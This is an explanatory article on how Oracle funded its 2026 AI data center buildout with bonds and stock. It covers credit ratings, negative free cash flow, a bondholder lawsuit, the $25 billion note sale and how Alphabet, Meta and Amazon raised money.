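# How Oracle split its 2026 fundraising between debt and equity

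## Why Oracle needed outside money by January 2026

Oracle is an American technology company that built its business on database software and also rents out computing power from data centers (cloud infrastructure). On 1 February 2026 it announced a plan to raise up to $50 billion that year, split about equally between bonds and stock, to build data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), as Malik reported in *Oracle Draws Retail Attention After Plan To Raise Up To $50B Debt* (2026). By then Oracle was spending far more cash than its business brought in, and its shares had fallen four months in a row.

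### Cash, debt and equity

A company that wants to build something expensive can spend cash it already has, borrow, or sell new shares in itself.

A bond, or note, is a loan divided into tradable pieces. The company must pay the buyer interest at a set rate and repay the full sum on a set date, whether or not the data center makes money. If the company fails, lenders have a claim on what it owns ahead of shareholders, but in good years they receive only their interest. Oracle sells senior unsecured notes, which are backed by the company's general promise to pay and not by any particular building or machine.

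New stock, or equity, has no repayment date. Shareholders own a fraction of the company and have a claim to whatever remains after lenders are paid, which may be a lot or nothing. The board can also choose to pay them dividends but doesn't have to. In December 2025, Oracle (2025) announced a dividend of $0.50 a share for the quarter. Issuing new shares dilutes existing shareholders, meaning that each of their shares represents a smaller fraction of the company.

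The rating agencies S&P, Moody's and Fitch grade companies on how likely they are to repay their debt. A grade of BBB- or better (Baa3 at Moody's) counts as investment grade, and anything lower is "junk". Many insurers and pension funds hold little or no junk debt, so a company that falls below investment grade has fewer buyers for its bonds and pays more interest to borrow. Investors' own judgment of the risk is reflected in a bond's spread, the extra yield it pays over a US Treasury bond of similar maturity. Spreads are usually measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

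In September 2025, S&P and Fitch rated Oracle BBB and Moody's rated it Baa2, the equivalent grade, according to the Substack newsletter sanj2f3 in *Oracle Inc (ORCL)*. A two-step downgrade would have made its bonds junk. S&P and Moody's also had negative outlooks on the company, meaning a downgrade was a real possibility. Both outlooks were still negative when the February plan came out, the bond manager TwentyFour reported in *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand*.

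Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus capital expenditure, the money it spends on long-lived assets such as servers. When it is negative, the company has to draw on savings or find new funding. A profitable company can have negative free cash flow because accountants spread the cost of a server over several years, while the company pays for it at once. In the quarter that ended on 30 November 2025, Oracle made a net profit of $6.1 billion, including a $2.7 billion pre-tax gain from selling its stake in the chip company Ampere, but its free cash flow was about -$10 billion.

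### The contracts and what they cost to fulfill

Oracle was spending this money to fulfill its contracts. In 2025 it agreed to provide OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, with $300 billion of computing power over five years. TwentyFour noted in *AI investment boom hits the bond market* that this came to $60 billion a year, more than Oracle's annual revenue at the time. Oracle reported that its remaining performance obligations, the revenue under contract for services it had not yet delivered, reached $455 billion at the end of August, up 359% in a year. By the end of November the figure was $523 billion, with new commitments from Meta and the chipmaker NVIDIA.

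Oracle had not yet received most of this money. In its *Form 10-Q* for the November quarter, a report to the US securities regulator, Oracle expected to turn about 10% of the $523 billion into revenue within twelve months, 30% over the next two years and 35% over the two years after that. Oracle has to have the equipment running before it can start earning the revenue. Its capital expenditure was $21.2 billion in fiscal 2025, the year to 31 May 2025 (Fortune, 2026). For fiscal 2026, executives forecast about $35 billion in September and raised the forecast to about $50 billion in December.

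The figures below, in billions of dollars, cover the first half of Oracle's fiscal 2026. They come from Oracle's accounts and earnings call, with first-quarter operating cash flow and free cash flow calculated by subtraction.

| | June–August 2025 | September–November 2025 | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 8.1 | 2.1 | 10.2 |
| Capital expenditure | 8.5 | 12.0 | 20.5 |
| Free cash flow | -0.4 | -10.0 | -10.3 |

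In the same six months a year earlier, capital expenditure had been $6.3 billion and operations had more than covered it.

On 30 November Oracle held $19.2 billion of cash. It had forecast $50 billion of capital expenditure for the year to May, of which about $29.5 billion remained to be spent. If operations brought in another $10 billion over those six months, the shortfall would be roughly $19 billion, which is all the cash Oracle had. It also had $8.1 billion of borrowings due within a year and was paying shareholders about $1.4 billion a quarter in dividends. Without the $17.9 billion it raised from new borrowing and the $4.3 billion it received from the Ampere sale in the six months to November, the same spending would have left it about $3 billion short.

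Oracle leases its data center buildings, so their cost is not part of its capital expenditure. At the end of November it had signed $248 billion of leases, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, that had not yet begun and so did not appear on its balance sheet. The leases run for fifteen to nineteen years and the OpenAI contract for five, so if OpenAI left at the end of its term, Oracle would need other customers to cover a decade or more of rent.

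Oracle also entered the AI boom with heavy debts. In the 2010s it borrowed to buy other companies and to buy back its own shares, according to IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle’s market access* (2026). The buybacks doubled co-founder and chairman Larry Ellison's fraction of the company, because he kept his shares while the total shrank. Oracle's borrowings rose from $92.6 billion in May 2025 to $108.1 billion six months later. Interest cost it $1.06 billion in the November quarter, 22% more than a year before. The Stack noted that larger cloud companies had paid for their data centers mostly with their own cash.

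### The September bonds and the data center loans

Investors were at first eager to lend. On 24 September 2025, Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in six parts, up from the $15 billion it had planned. Bondholders later said this was about two weeks after the OpenAI contract. Treasury & Risk (2025) reported that orders peaked at nearly $88 billion and that the sale was the second largest in the US investment-grade market that year.

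| Due in September | Amount ($ billion) | Annual interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 3.0 | 4.45% |
| 2032 | 3.0 | 4.80% |
| 2035 | 4.0 | 5.20% |
| 2045 | 2.5 | 5.875% |
| 2055 | 3.5 | 5.95% |
| 2065 | 2.0 | 6.10% |

Together the six bonds cost Oracle about $960 million a year in interest. Strong demand let the banks lower the spread on the $2 billion 40-year bond from the initial suggestion of about 165 basis points to 137, which saves Oracle between $5 million and $6 million a year.

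About seven weeks later, news emerged of $38 billion in loans for two data center projects, in Texas and Wisconsin, that would serve the OpenAI contract. Reports differ on who was borrowing. Insurance Journal (2026) described Oracle as returning to the market for the loans, whereas Treasury & Risk (2026) wrote of banks providing debt for data centers "tied to Oracle". Oracle's accounts fit the second description better. The September bonds more than explain the rise in its borrowings up to 30 November, and it reported no other significant change in its borrowing arrangements. Most likely, the companies that own the sites are the borrowers, and Oracle will cover the loans indirectly by paying rent. The difference matters less to Oracle's bondholders than it may seem, since Oracle pays rent and bond interest from the same cash.

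The banks that made the loans had trouble selling them to other investors. IFR reported that by early February, both bond and loan investors had grown wary of holding more Oracle debt.

### The fall in the shares and the December commitment

Oracle's shares reached a record on 10 September 2025, when investors briefly valued the company at almost $1 trillion. By 10 December the shares had lost about a third of their value. That evening Oracle published its results for the November quarter. Capital expenditure was $12 billion, compared with the $8.25 billion analysts had expected, and cloud sales fell slightly short of estimates. The next day the shares dropped 11% to $198.85, as Ford and King reported in *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending* (2025). Analysts had also begun to doubt OpenAI's prospects as competition from Google grew. In January 2026 Oracle's shares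 fell a further 15.6%.

Lenders were nervous too. On 11 December, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt against default for five years cost as much as $141,000 a year, or 1.41%, the highest price since April 2009. Ford and King noted that traders had come to treat this insurance as a gauge of AI risk in general, so part of the price may reflect more than Oracle's own finances.

The first question on Oracle's *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, on 10 December, was how much money the company needed to raise. Clay Magouyrk, one of its two chief executives, gave no figure, but said Oracle would need less than the $100 billion or more that some analysts expected, perhaps substantially less. He said some customers might bring their own chips, and some suppliers might rent chips to Oracle instead of selling them, letting Oracle pay as its own revenue came in. Magouyrk also argued that Oracle spends only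 a couple of months paying for capacity at each data center before it earns revenue, because it buys the equipment late and pays nothing for a site until the owner delivers it.

That argument depends on customers who can pay. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, asked what Oracle would do if one of the largest could not. Magouyrk answered that Oracle could move capacity to another customer within hours, and that new customers usually had it in use two or three days later. This addresses the engineering, but it is harder to know whether other customers would want $60 billion of computing a year at a price that covers Oracle's costs. Magouyrk said only that demand was strong.

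On the same call, Doug Kehring, Oracle's principal financial officer, committed the company to keeping its investment-grade rating. IFR called this a major shift, since Oracle had never had a formal debt policy. Kehring named public bonds, bank loans and private debt as ways to fund the growth, along with the arrangements for customers' and suppliers' chips, but did not mention selling stock. Oracle's rating was two steps above junk, however, and two agencies had negative outlooks on it. The company could not be confident of keeping an investment-grade rating if it covered tens of billions of dollars of negative free cash flow with debt alone.

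### The bondholders' lawsuit

On 14 January 2026, investors who had bought the September bonds sued Oracle in a New York state court. The lead plaintiff is the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan, and the case is a proposed class action on behalf of all buyers in the same position. The investors also sued Ellison, former chief executive Safra Catz, chief accounting officer Maria Smith and the 16 banks that underwrote the sale. The banks include Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America's securities arm, according to *Securities Class Action Against Oracle, Major US Banks* (2026) by Scott+Scott, the plaintiffs' law firm.

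Much of the bondholders' case concerns the word "may" in the offering documents, where Oracle warned that it "may incur additional indebtedness in the future". The bondholders say this misled them because Oracle was already planning to borrow more. They also allege that the documents hid how heavily Oracle depended on building data centers for OpenAI. When the $38 billion of loans came to light, they say, their bonds lost value and began to trade at yields typical of lower-rated companies. There is little doubt that the bonds fell in price, since IFR put buyers' paper losses at more than $1 billion in early February, even after a rally. The cause is less certain, because worries about AI spending in general were growing over the same months.

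The plaintiffs are suing under the Securities Act of 1933 and have not said how much money they are seeking. Under that law, they generally need to show only that the offering documents contained an important misstatement or omission, not that anyone meant to deceive them, so the case is easier to win than one for fraud.

Bondholders suing Oracle allege that about $300 billion of the $455 billion in contracted revenue it reported for August 2025 came from OpenAI, while Oracle had credited the jump to "certain significant cloud contracts". *Oracle to Face Bondholders Who Say It Hid Its OpenAI Risk* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Justice Andrew Borrok refused Oracle's request to dismiss the case on 2 December 2026. According to another account of the decision, which Ehsan cites, Borrok wrote that Oracle "could not speak a half-truth" in this way. He has not decided whether the allegations are true.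 The next stage is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, which could make details of the OpenAI contract public. Oracle declined to comment when the bondholders sued, and as of 3 December it had not commented on the ruling and had never published OpenAI's share of its contracted revenue.

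## The February plan and why half of it was equity

On 1 February, two and a half weeks after the bondholders sued, Oracle (2026) published its funding plan for calendar 2026. It expected to raise $45 billion to $50 billion, before fees, to build capacity for cloud customers including OpenAI, Meta, NVIDIA, AMD, TikTok and xAI.

Oracle planned to raise about half of the money as equity. It would start with mandatory convertible preferred stock, which pays a fixed dividend and must turn into common stock on a set date. It would also sell up to $20 billion of common stock through an at-the-market program, in which brokers gradually sell new shares at the market price. The other half would come from a single sale of senior unsecured bonds early in the year, and Oracle did not expect to issue any more bonds in 2026. The plan was not binding. Oracle warned that its needs could change, for example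 if a customer could not fund its commitments, and said it had no general obligation to update the plan.

On the Sunday, Oracle gave no exact figure for the bonds. Bloomberg reported that they would probably raise $20 billion to $25 billion, according to Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up*. The next day Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds. The amounts below match those published by Freshfields (2026), the law firm that advised Oracle on the sales.

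| Part of the plan | Amount ($ billion) | Lead bank | Date in 2026 | Status in early February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior unsecured bonds | 25 | Goldman Sachs | Priced 2 February | Certain: investors had agreed to buy |
| Mandatory convertible preferred stock | 5 | Citigroup | Agreed 2 February, closed 5 February | Certain: sale completed |
| Common stock, sold gradually | Up to 20 | Citigroup | Program set up 2 February | Authorized only |

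Only $30 billion of the plan was certain, and $25 billion of that was debt. In its filing on the share program, Oracle (2026) stated that it had no obligation to sell any shares and could suspend sales at any time. In March, Oracle reported that it had not started selling shares under the program.

Oracle's filings for the sales also allow it to use the money for "general corporate purposes", a standard phrase that can cover repaying old debt or buying another company. This is much broader than the aim in the announcement, but the difference may not matter much in practice, because a dollar raised for data centers frees another dollar for something else.

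### How much money Oracle needed

Oracle was worth roughly $400 billion in early February, going by IFR's estimate that it had lost $600 billion from a peak of almost $1 trillion. That value was what investors would pay for a claim on its future profits, and Oracle could use it to buy servers only by issuing new shares. Its need for funding depended on its cash flow. In the twelve months to November 2025, Oracle's capital expenditure was 58% of its sales, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*.

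Analysts expected the deficits to last for years. IFR's *Oracle takes bottom-up approach to funding 2026 capex* (2026) cited forecasts from the data company LSEG of free cash flow of -$23.6 billion in fiscal 2026, -$21.4 billion in fiscal 2027 and -$17.9 billion in fiscal 2028. Capital expenditure would rise from $50 billion a year to $75 billion over the same period.

These forecasts imply free cash flow of roughly -$26 billion for the thirteen months from December 2025 to the end of 2026. Oracle would also need $6 billion for dividends and $8.1 billion to repay borrowings, bringing the total to about $40 billion. The February plan would have covered this with several billion dollars to spare.

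Oracle could also have covered its cash deficit with the $25 billion of bonds and the $19.2 billion of cash it already held, but it would have ended the year with perhaps $4 billion in the bank and another large deficit ahead. Oracle's cash needs therefore explain why it had to raise money in 2026, but not why it planned to raise half of it by selling stock.

IFR described the package as funding the $50 billion of capital expenditure planned for the year. The size of the package matches that figure only by coincidence. Oracle's spending forecast was for the fiscal year to May 2026, and the company had already spent $20.5 billion of the $50 billion by the end of November 2025.

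### The credit rating

Oracle said it chose the mix to keep "a solid investment-grade balance sheet". Rating agencies judge this partly by leverage, the ratio of a company's debt to its yearly earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization (EBITDA). EBITDA roughly measures what the business earns before it pays its lenders. Each agency adjusts debt and EBITDA in its own way, so their ratios are not directly comparable.

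Moody's, Fitch and S&P all left Oracle's rating unchanged after the announcement, IFR reported. Of two later articles, Ranganathan's *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy* gives more of the reasoning at Moody's and Fitch, and PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* (2026) gives more of S&P's.

| Agency | Rating in February | Outlook | View of leverage |
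|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Baa2 | Negative | Could approach 5 for a time |
| S&P | BBB | Negative | Above 4 is too high for a BBB rating |
| Fitch | BBB | Stable | A sustained ratio above 3.5, or above 4 with rents included, would count against Oracle |

Moody's explained its negative outlook by comparing Oracle with the other hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centers. None of them, it wrote, was "as leveraged or cash flow negative as Oracle" at the start of its building program. Fitch was less concerned. In The DESK's *Investor Demand* (2026), Fitch analyst Rahul Bhojwani attributed Oracle's heavy spending to multi-year contracts that oblige it to supply computing power, and he expected the company to fund that spending with both debt and equity.

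In July, S&P lowered its forecast of the ratio for fiscal 2027 from 4.8 to around 4.5, partly because of the preferred stock and the planned $20 billion of common stock. It also took both as evidence that Oracle was serious about remaining investment grade. But in the same report, S&P cut Oracle's rating by one step because the company's spending plans had grown so much.

Ranganathan reported that Oracle's debt of $129.5 billion in May 2026 was about 4.3 times its EBITDA, which implies EBITDA of about $30 billion. Borrowing another $25 billion would have added 0.8 to the ratio and taken it above 5. Oracle's credit rating was two steps above junk, so it had little room for that increase.

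A junk rating would have hurt Oracle in other ways besides raising the interest on its new bonds. Ranganathan noted that the interest rate on a $10 billion credit line depends on Oracle's rating, and so does the funding of some large projects, including $14 billion of debt for a data center campus in Michigan. Oracle has warned that a downgrade could also affect the terms of its data center leases.

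Oracle's credit rating is the best-supported reason for the stock sale. Oracle gave this reason in advance, and at least one rating agency responded as the company had hoped. The timing also fits, since Oracle had committed to an investment-grade rating only seven weeks earlier.

### Whether investors would have lent the whole sum

Some bond investors doubted that they could keep buying Oracle's debt. Funds usually limit how much they lend to any one company, however safe it seems. One portfolio manager told IFR that "everyone owns it", and that the bonds might therefore trade at lower prices than Oracle's finances justified. The manager saw the stock sales as a sign that Oracle knew it could not rely on investment-grade bond buyers for all its funding. IFR put Oracle's debt at almost $133 billion after the February sale and cited analysts who thought it could approach $300 billion by the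 end of the decade.

Investors placed more than $125 billion of orders for the $25 billion of bonds on offer, but by then Oracle had said that it would sell stock and did not expect to issue more bonds that year. According to Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026), Oracle's debt had traded like junk for weeks before the equity announcement improved investor sentiment. The orders therefore don't show that Oracle could have sold $50 billion of bonds on similar terms. It might have sold that much, but probably at a higher interest rate.

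Equity also makes bonds safer, since shareholders take losses before lenders do. IFR reported that the preferred stock and the share program helped Oracle get better terms on the bonds. It did not say how much better, and Oracle still had to offer slightly higher yields than its existing bonds paid. Each 0.1 percentage point on $25 billion of bonds changes the annual interest by $25 million, which is small compared with the amount of stock Oracle was offering to sell.

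Common stock also carries no fixed payments. Oracle pays an average of about 5.3% a year on the bonds it sold in September 2025. At that rate, borrowing $20 billion would cost nearly $1.1 billion a year in interest, and Oracle would have to repay the $20 billion later. Its dividend is $0.50 a quarter, or about 1.25% a year at a share price of $160. Dividends on $20 billion of new stock would therefore cost about $250 million a year, and the board could reduce or stop them if OpenAI failed to pay.

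The preferred stock pays a 6.5% dividend, higher than the interest rate on any of the September bonds, and companies can generally deduct interest from their taxable income but not dividends. Until the stock converts, Oracle therefore pays more cash each year on this $5 billion than it would on ordinary bonds. But Oracle never has to repay the $5 billion, and S&P gave it credit for the sale.

### Why companies usually avoid selling stock

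Companies tend to spend their own cash first, then borrow, and sell stock last. The economists Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf gave the standard explanation in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (1984). Managers know more about their company than investors do, and they prefer to sell shares when the price is too high. Investors understand this, so they treat a sale of stock as bad news.

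Suppose a company's existing business is worth either $150 million or $50 million, and only the managers know which. The company needs $100 million for a project that will be worth $110 million. Investors think the two values are equally likely, so they price the existing shares at $110 million, which is the business's average value of $100 million plus the $10 million gain from the project. To raise $100 million, the company must give the new shareholders 100/210 of itself, or about 48%.

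If the business is worth $150 million, this is a bad deal for the existing shareholders. With the project, the company is worth $260 million and their 52% comes to about $136 million, less than the $150 million they would have had without it. Managers who act for those shareholders will therefore pass up a profitable project, and only the company with the $50 million business will sell stock. Investors realize this, so when a company announces a sale, they cut the value of its shares to $60 million.

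Safe debt avoids the problem because lenders don't need to know exactly what the business is worth, as long as it is worth enough to repay them. If we ignore interest, the better company could borrow $100 million, repay it out of the $260 million and leave its shareholders with $160 million.

The theory partly applies to Oracle. Outsiders knew less than Oracle's managers, especially about the OpenAI contract, which Oracle had never described in detail. A cautious investor could reasonably wonder whether the managers were selling stock because they had doubts about the contract.

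Oracle's timing makes it less likely that it was trying to exploit a high share price. By early February the shares had fallen about 60% from their September peak. If Oracle had wanted to sell expensive stock, it could have done so in September, when it sold $18 billion of bonds instead. The timing isn't conclusive, because managers with bad news may want to sell stock even at a low price if they expect the price to fall further.

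The case for borrowing first also weakens as a company's debt becomes riskier. Lenders who worry about repayment must, like stock investors, guess what the business is worth, so debt loses some of its advantage over stock. Oracle's lenders were worried, as the price of insuring its debt had shown in December. Oracle sold stock after using much of its capacity for safe debt, which is compatible with the theory.

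Oracle turned to equity sooner than Lindsay Tyler and David Hamburger, credit analysts at Morgan Stanley, had expected. According to The DESK, they had thought Oracle would wait to do so until it was in greater danger of a junk rating. They concluded that Oracle saw renting out AI chips as a change in its business that needed more money from shareholders.

### The other ways to pay

Oracle was already leasing its data center buildings, and more leases would not have protected its rating. S&P adds lease commitments to a company's debt even when accounting rules keep them off the balance sheet. PPC Land reported that by July S&P was counting $260 billion of them. David Gonzales of Moody's told Ranganathan that leasing reduces the money a company needs upfront but leaves it less flexible, because it can't sell or borrow against a building it doesn't own.

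Project loans were becoming harder to arrange because banks were still struggling to sell on the $38 billion in loans for the Texas and Wisconsin projects. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that concerns about Oracle's spending and debt had led the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to withdraw from a $10 billion data center project that Oracle intended for OpenAI. Blue Owl later told Reuters that Oracle's debt had nothing to do with the decision.

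Suspending the dividend for one year would have been simple, diluted nobody, and saved about $5.6 billion, more than the preferred stock raised. Oracle kept paying it, even while asking investors for more cash. One argument for this is that some funds own a stock for its dividend and may sell if the company stops paying, which would have lowered the price of the shares Oracle was about to issue. The dividend was also only about a ninth of the $50 billion, so Oracle would still have had to raise most of the money.

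Customers could also pay for the chips. In March Oracle said that most of the recent growth in its contracted revenue came from large AI contracts for which it did not expect to raise extra money. Under these contracts, customers either pay in advance so that Oracle can buy the chips, or supply their own. This is probably the best alternative for Oracle, since the customer bears the cost, but it was less useful for contracts Oracle had already signed, unless the customers agreed to change them.

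Oracle could have built more slowly, too, but only by delaying revenue and risking a breach of its commitments to customers.

### What Amazon, Alphabet and Meta did

Oracle was the first hyperscaler to sell stock to the public to pay for AI data centers, according to IFR. Its larger rivals planned to spend much more. Around the time of Oracle's announcement, Amazon forecast 2026 capital expenditure of $200 billion, Google's parent Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion. None of them raised money by selling stock at that point. They had large profits from other businesses and little debt. Ranganathan reported that they and Microsoft each had debt of less than one year's EBITDA.

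On 1 June, four months after Oracle announced its plan, Alphabet announced that it would raise $80 billion of equity, despite what Axios' *Alphabet seeks $80 billion to fund AI buildout* (2026) called historically high cash flow. The total grew to $90 billion within days. Cleary Gottlieb's *Alphabet in Upsized $90 Billion Equity Offerings* (2026) lists $20.7 billion of common stock, $19.3 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock, $10 billion of stock for the investment company Berkshire Hathaway and an at-the-market program of up to $40 billion.

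Alphabet's original $80 billion figure overstates how much of the money was for data centers. Alphabet meant to use most of the $40 billion program to change how it pays the taxes due when employees receive stock. For this reason, Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* excluded $30 billion and treated the remaining $50 billion as the relevant part.

Meta turned to equity in late October with a plan to raise $97.5 billion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Eyes Record $97.5 Billion Equity Raise to Fund AI Expansion* (2026). It sold $25 billion of common stock at $625 a share and $12.5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock. Hoffman (2026) reported in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI* that the rest, about $60 billion, was to come from a new class of non-voting shares.

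Meta used forward sales for its $25 billion offering, in which banks borrow existing shares and sell them to investors, and the company delivers new shares and collects its money later. Meta has until 19 November 2027 to do so, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026).

Amazon has kept to debt. In July it sold bonds to raise at least $25 billion (Stanciuc, *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*, 2026). On 1 December it proposed $13 billion of convertible notes (Dow Jones, *Amazon Proposes $13 Billion Debt Offering*, 2026). These notes are loans that can turn into shares, so they may dilute Amazon's shareholders, but Amazon must repay any that do not convert.

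Alphabet and Meta also sold stock to pay for part of their AI spending, though both could have borrowed far more without coming near a junk rating. Their sales make Oracle's look less like a sign of weakness, which was a reasonable view in February, when no stronger rival had needed to sell stock. Oracle was in a much weaker position, though, and had to persuade lenders that it would stop borrowing for a while.

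### How investors reacted

Oracle's shares closed at about $164.50 on Friday 30 January, judging by the size of Monday's fall. They fell between 2.5% and 3% to $160.06 on Monday 2 February, and a little over 3% more on Tuesday. IFR reported a price of $136.48 at the end of the week, though this may be Thursday's close. At that price, the shares had lost about 17% since the Friday before the announcement.

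The order of events on Monday suggests that the plan did not cause that day's fall in Oracle's shares. Investors had known about the plan since Sunday, and the shares were up roughly 2% by midday. At noon Oracle responded on X to a weekend *Wall Street Journal* report that NVIDIA might scale back a planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI. Oracle said the deal between NVIDIA and OpenAI had "zero impact" on its own financial relationship with OpenAI, and that it remained confident OpenAI could pay. The shares immediately turned and were soon down 2%, according to Lichtenberg and Roytburg (2026), in *Oracle defused ‘the key risk going into 2026,’ BofA argues*. The post seems to have drawn attention to doubts about whether OpenAI could pay.

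Other technology stocks were falling for related reasons. Microsoft's shares had dropped 12% after it disclosed that 45% of its future cloud growth depended on OpenAI, and NVIDIA's had also fallen. Neither company was selling stock, so Oracle's plan cannot explain their losses. Most of Oracle's fall came from Wednesday onward, when the plan was no longer news, so concern about OpenAI and AI spending was more likely the main cause.

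The plan may still have contributed to the 17% fall. Shareholders knew that Oracle could begin selling up to $20 billion of stock from Thursday, which gave them a reason to sell before it did. Some of the preferred stock went to convertible arbitrage funds, which usually bet against a company's common stock to offset their risk, and this would have added to the selling. It isn't possible to say how much of the fall came from either.

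Bondholders fared better. All six of the September bonds rose in price that week, although their buyers still had unrealized losses. New equity protects existing lenders at no cost to them, because the money it raises absorbs losses before theirs does. Existing shareholders end up owning a smaller part of the company, so it is not surprising that the two groups responded differently to the plan.

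Credit analysts mostly welcomed the plan. Yuri Seliger and Sohyun Marie Lee of Bank of America had seen uncertainty about hyperscalers' borrowing as the main risk for 2026, and Oracle had now told the market how much it would borrow and when. They noted that the spread on Meta's bonds narrowed by about three basis points on Monday. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities, long an optimist about technology stocks, saw the plan as Oracle "doubling down" on AI, according to Axios.

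Much of the approval applied only to 2026. Tom Murphy, who manages investment-grade bonds at Columbia Threadneedle, told IFR that the plan had removed the threat hanging over Oracle for the year, but that investors would then have to work out its needs again. Tyler and Hamburger at Morgan Stanley expected bonds to do well at first but were cautious about the longer term, since Oracle had several more years of expensive building ahead.

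## The $25 billion bond sale

Oracle sold the debt half of its plan on Monday 2 February 2026, when Goldman Sachs and five other banks took orders and set the prices. Investors paid for the notes that Wednesday. The sale had eight series, each with its own size, interest rate and repayment date.

In the table, the coupon is the yearly interest Oracle pays as a percentage of a note's face value. The yield is the buyer's return, given the price paid for the note. The amounts and coupons come from Oracle's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, and the spreads and yields come from Informa Connect's *Big Volume From a Thin Calendar* (2026).

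| Due | Amount ($ billion) | Coupon | Spread (basis points) | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2029, floating rate | 0.5 | SOFR + 1.11% | 111 over SOFR | Varies |
| February 2029 | 3.0 | 4.55% | 95 | 4.596% |
| February 2031 | 3.5 | 4.95% | 115 | 4.988% |
| May 2033 | 3.0 | 5.35% | 130 | 5.354% |
| February 2036 | 5.0 | 5.70% | 145 | 5.729% |
| February 2046 | 2.25 | 6.55% | 170 | 6.558% |
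| February 2056 | 5.0 | 6.70% | 180 | 6.714% |
| February 2066 | 2.75 | 6.85% | 195 | 6.864% |

SOFR is the going rate for overnight loans secured by US Treasury bonds. The interest rate on the $500 million floating-rate series rises and falls with it, while the rates on the other seven series stay the same until Oracle repays the notes.

### Yields and interest cost

The banks priced the notes due in 2036 against the US Treasury bond due in November 2035, which yielded 4.279%. Adding Oracle's spread of 1.45 percentage points gave a yield of 5.729%. The coupon is slightly lower, at 5.70%, so Oracle sold the notes at a small discount. A buyer paid $997.82 for a $1,000 note and will receive $57 a year for ten years, then the full $1,000. The extra $2.18 lifts the yield to 5.729%. Discounts on the seven fixed-rate series totaled about $38 million.

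Those seven series cost Oracle about $1.43 billion a year in interest, an average coupon of 5.82%. The banks priced the floating-rate notes to match the fixed notes due on the same day, which implies roughly another $23 million a year. The total is about $360 million a quarter. Oracle's interest expense was $1.06 billion in the November quarter, so the sale raises it by about a third unless Oracle uses some of the money to repay older debt.

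Oracle had borrowed more cheaply in September 2025, when the six bonds it sold carried an average coupon of about 5.3%. The coupon on its 40-year notes rose from 6.10% to 6.85% in less than five months. About three quarters of that increase came from the wider spread investors wanted for lending to Oracle, and the rest came from slightly higher Treasury yields.

Oracle also paid more than its credit rating alone would suggest. GE Vernova, a maker of power equipment, was the only other company to sell investment-grade bonds that Monday, and its ten-year notes had a spread of 65 basis points. S&P rated both companies BBB, although it had a positive outlook for GE Vernova and a negative one for Oracle. On $5 billion of notes, Oracle's extra 80 basis points cost it $40 million a year. TwentyFour put the average spread on BBB corporate bonds at about 95 basis points and attributed Oracle's higher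 spread to uncertainty about AI and about how many more bonds were coming.

### Repayment dates

| Decade | Principal due ($ billion) | Share of the sale |
|---|---|---|
| 2020s | 3.5 | 14% |
| 2030s | 11.5 | 46% |
| 2040s | 2.25 | 9% |
| 2050s | 5.0 | 20% |
| 2060s | 2.75 | 11% |

Companies usually repay a large bond by selling a new one, which is risky when lenders are nervous. If the whole $25 billion came due at once, a bad month in the bond market could threaten the company. The due dates are spread out, so Oracle never has to replace more than $5 billion of these notes in one year.

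The first repayment is due in February 2029. In early 2026, analysts expected Oracle's free cash flow to still be negative in fiscal 2028, which ends in May 2028, so none of this debt comes due in the years they expected Oracle to be short of cash.

Selling several maturities also brings in more buyers. Life insurers and pension funds tend to want long bonds because they have payments to make decades from now, while investors who may need their money sooner prefer notes that mature in a few years.

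The drawback is that lenders charge higher interest on longer loans. If all the fixed-rate notes had carried the three-year coupon of 4.55%, Oracle would pay about $310 million less in interest a year. But it probably could not have sold that many three-year notes at that rate, and it would have had to refinance all of them in 2029. Oracle will pay about $7.5 billion in interest on the $2.75 billion of 2066 notes if it doesn't repay them early. It will also still owe $10 billion from this sale at the start of 2046, long after the five-year OpenAI contract should have ended.

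### Early redemption and protection for noteholders

Oracle can repay the fixed-rate notes early, but a "make-whole" provision would make that expensive. Under the usual formula, the company pays the face value or the present value of the remaining payments, whichever is higher. It calculates the present value by discounting those payments at the current Treasury yield plus a small fixed margin. Informa Connect lists the margin as 15 basis points for the notes due in 2029, 25 for those due in 2036 and 30 for the three longest series.

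If Oracle had redeemed the 2036 notes soon after the sale, with the Treasury yield still at 4.279%, the discount rate would have been 4.529%. Because that is well below the 5.70% coupon, Oracle would have had to pay about $109 for each $100 of face value, a premium of roughly $460 million on $5 billion. In 2031, with five years left and the same Treasury yield, the premium would be about $250 million. It would disappear only if Treasury yields rose above about 5.45%.

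The formula values the notes as if Oracle were almost as safe a borrower as the US government, so Oracle can't cheaply replace them with lower-rate notes if its credit improves. It could instead buy them from investors at the market price, or wait until it can redeem them at face value. It can do that in the last month before maturity for the fixed-rate notes due in 2029 and 2031, and in the last six months for the three longest series.

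Noteholders have fewer protections in other respects. The notes are unsecured, so in a bankruptcy any lender with a claim on a specific building or machine would be repaid from that asset first. Many of the data centers also don't belong to Oracle. Vantage Data Centers is developing the Texas and Wisconsin sites, with Oracle as the intended tenant, according to The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026). This supports the view that Oracle is not the borrower on the $38 billion of loans for those projects.

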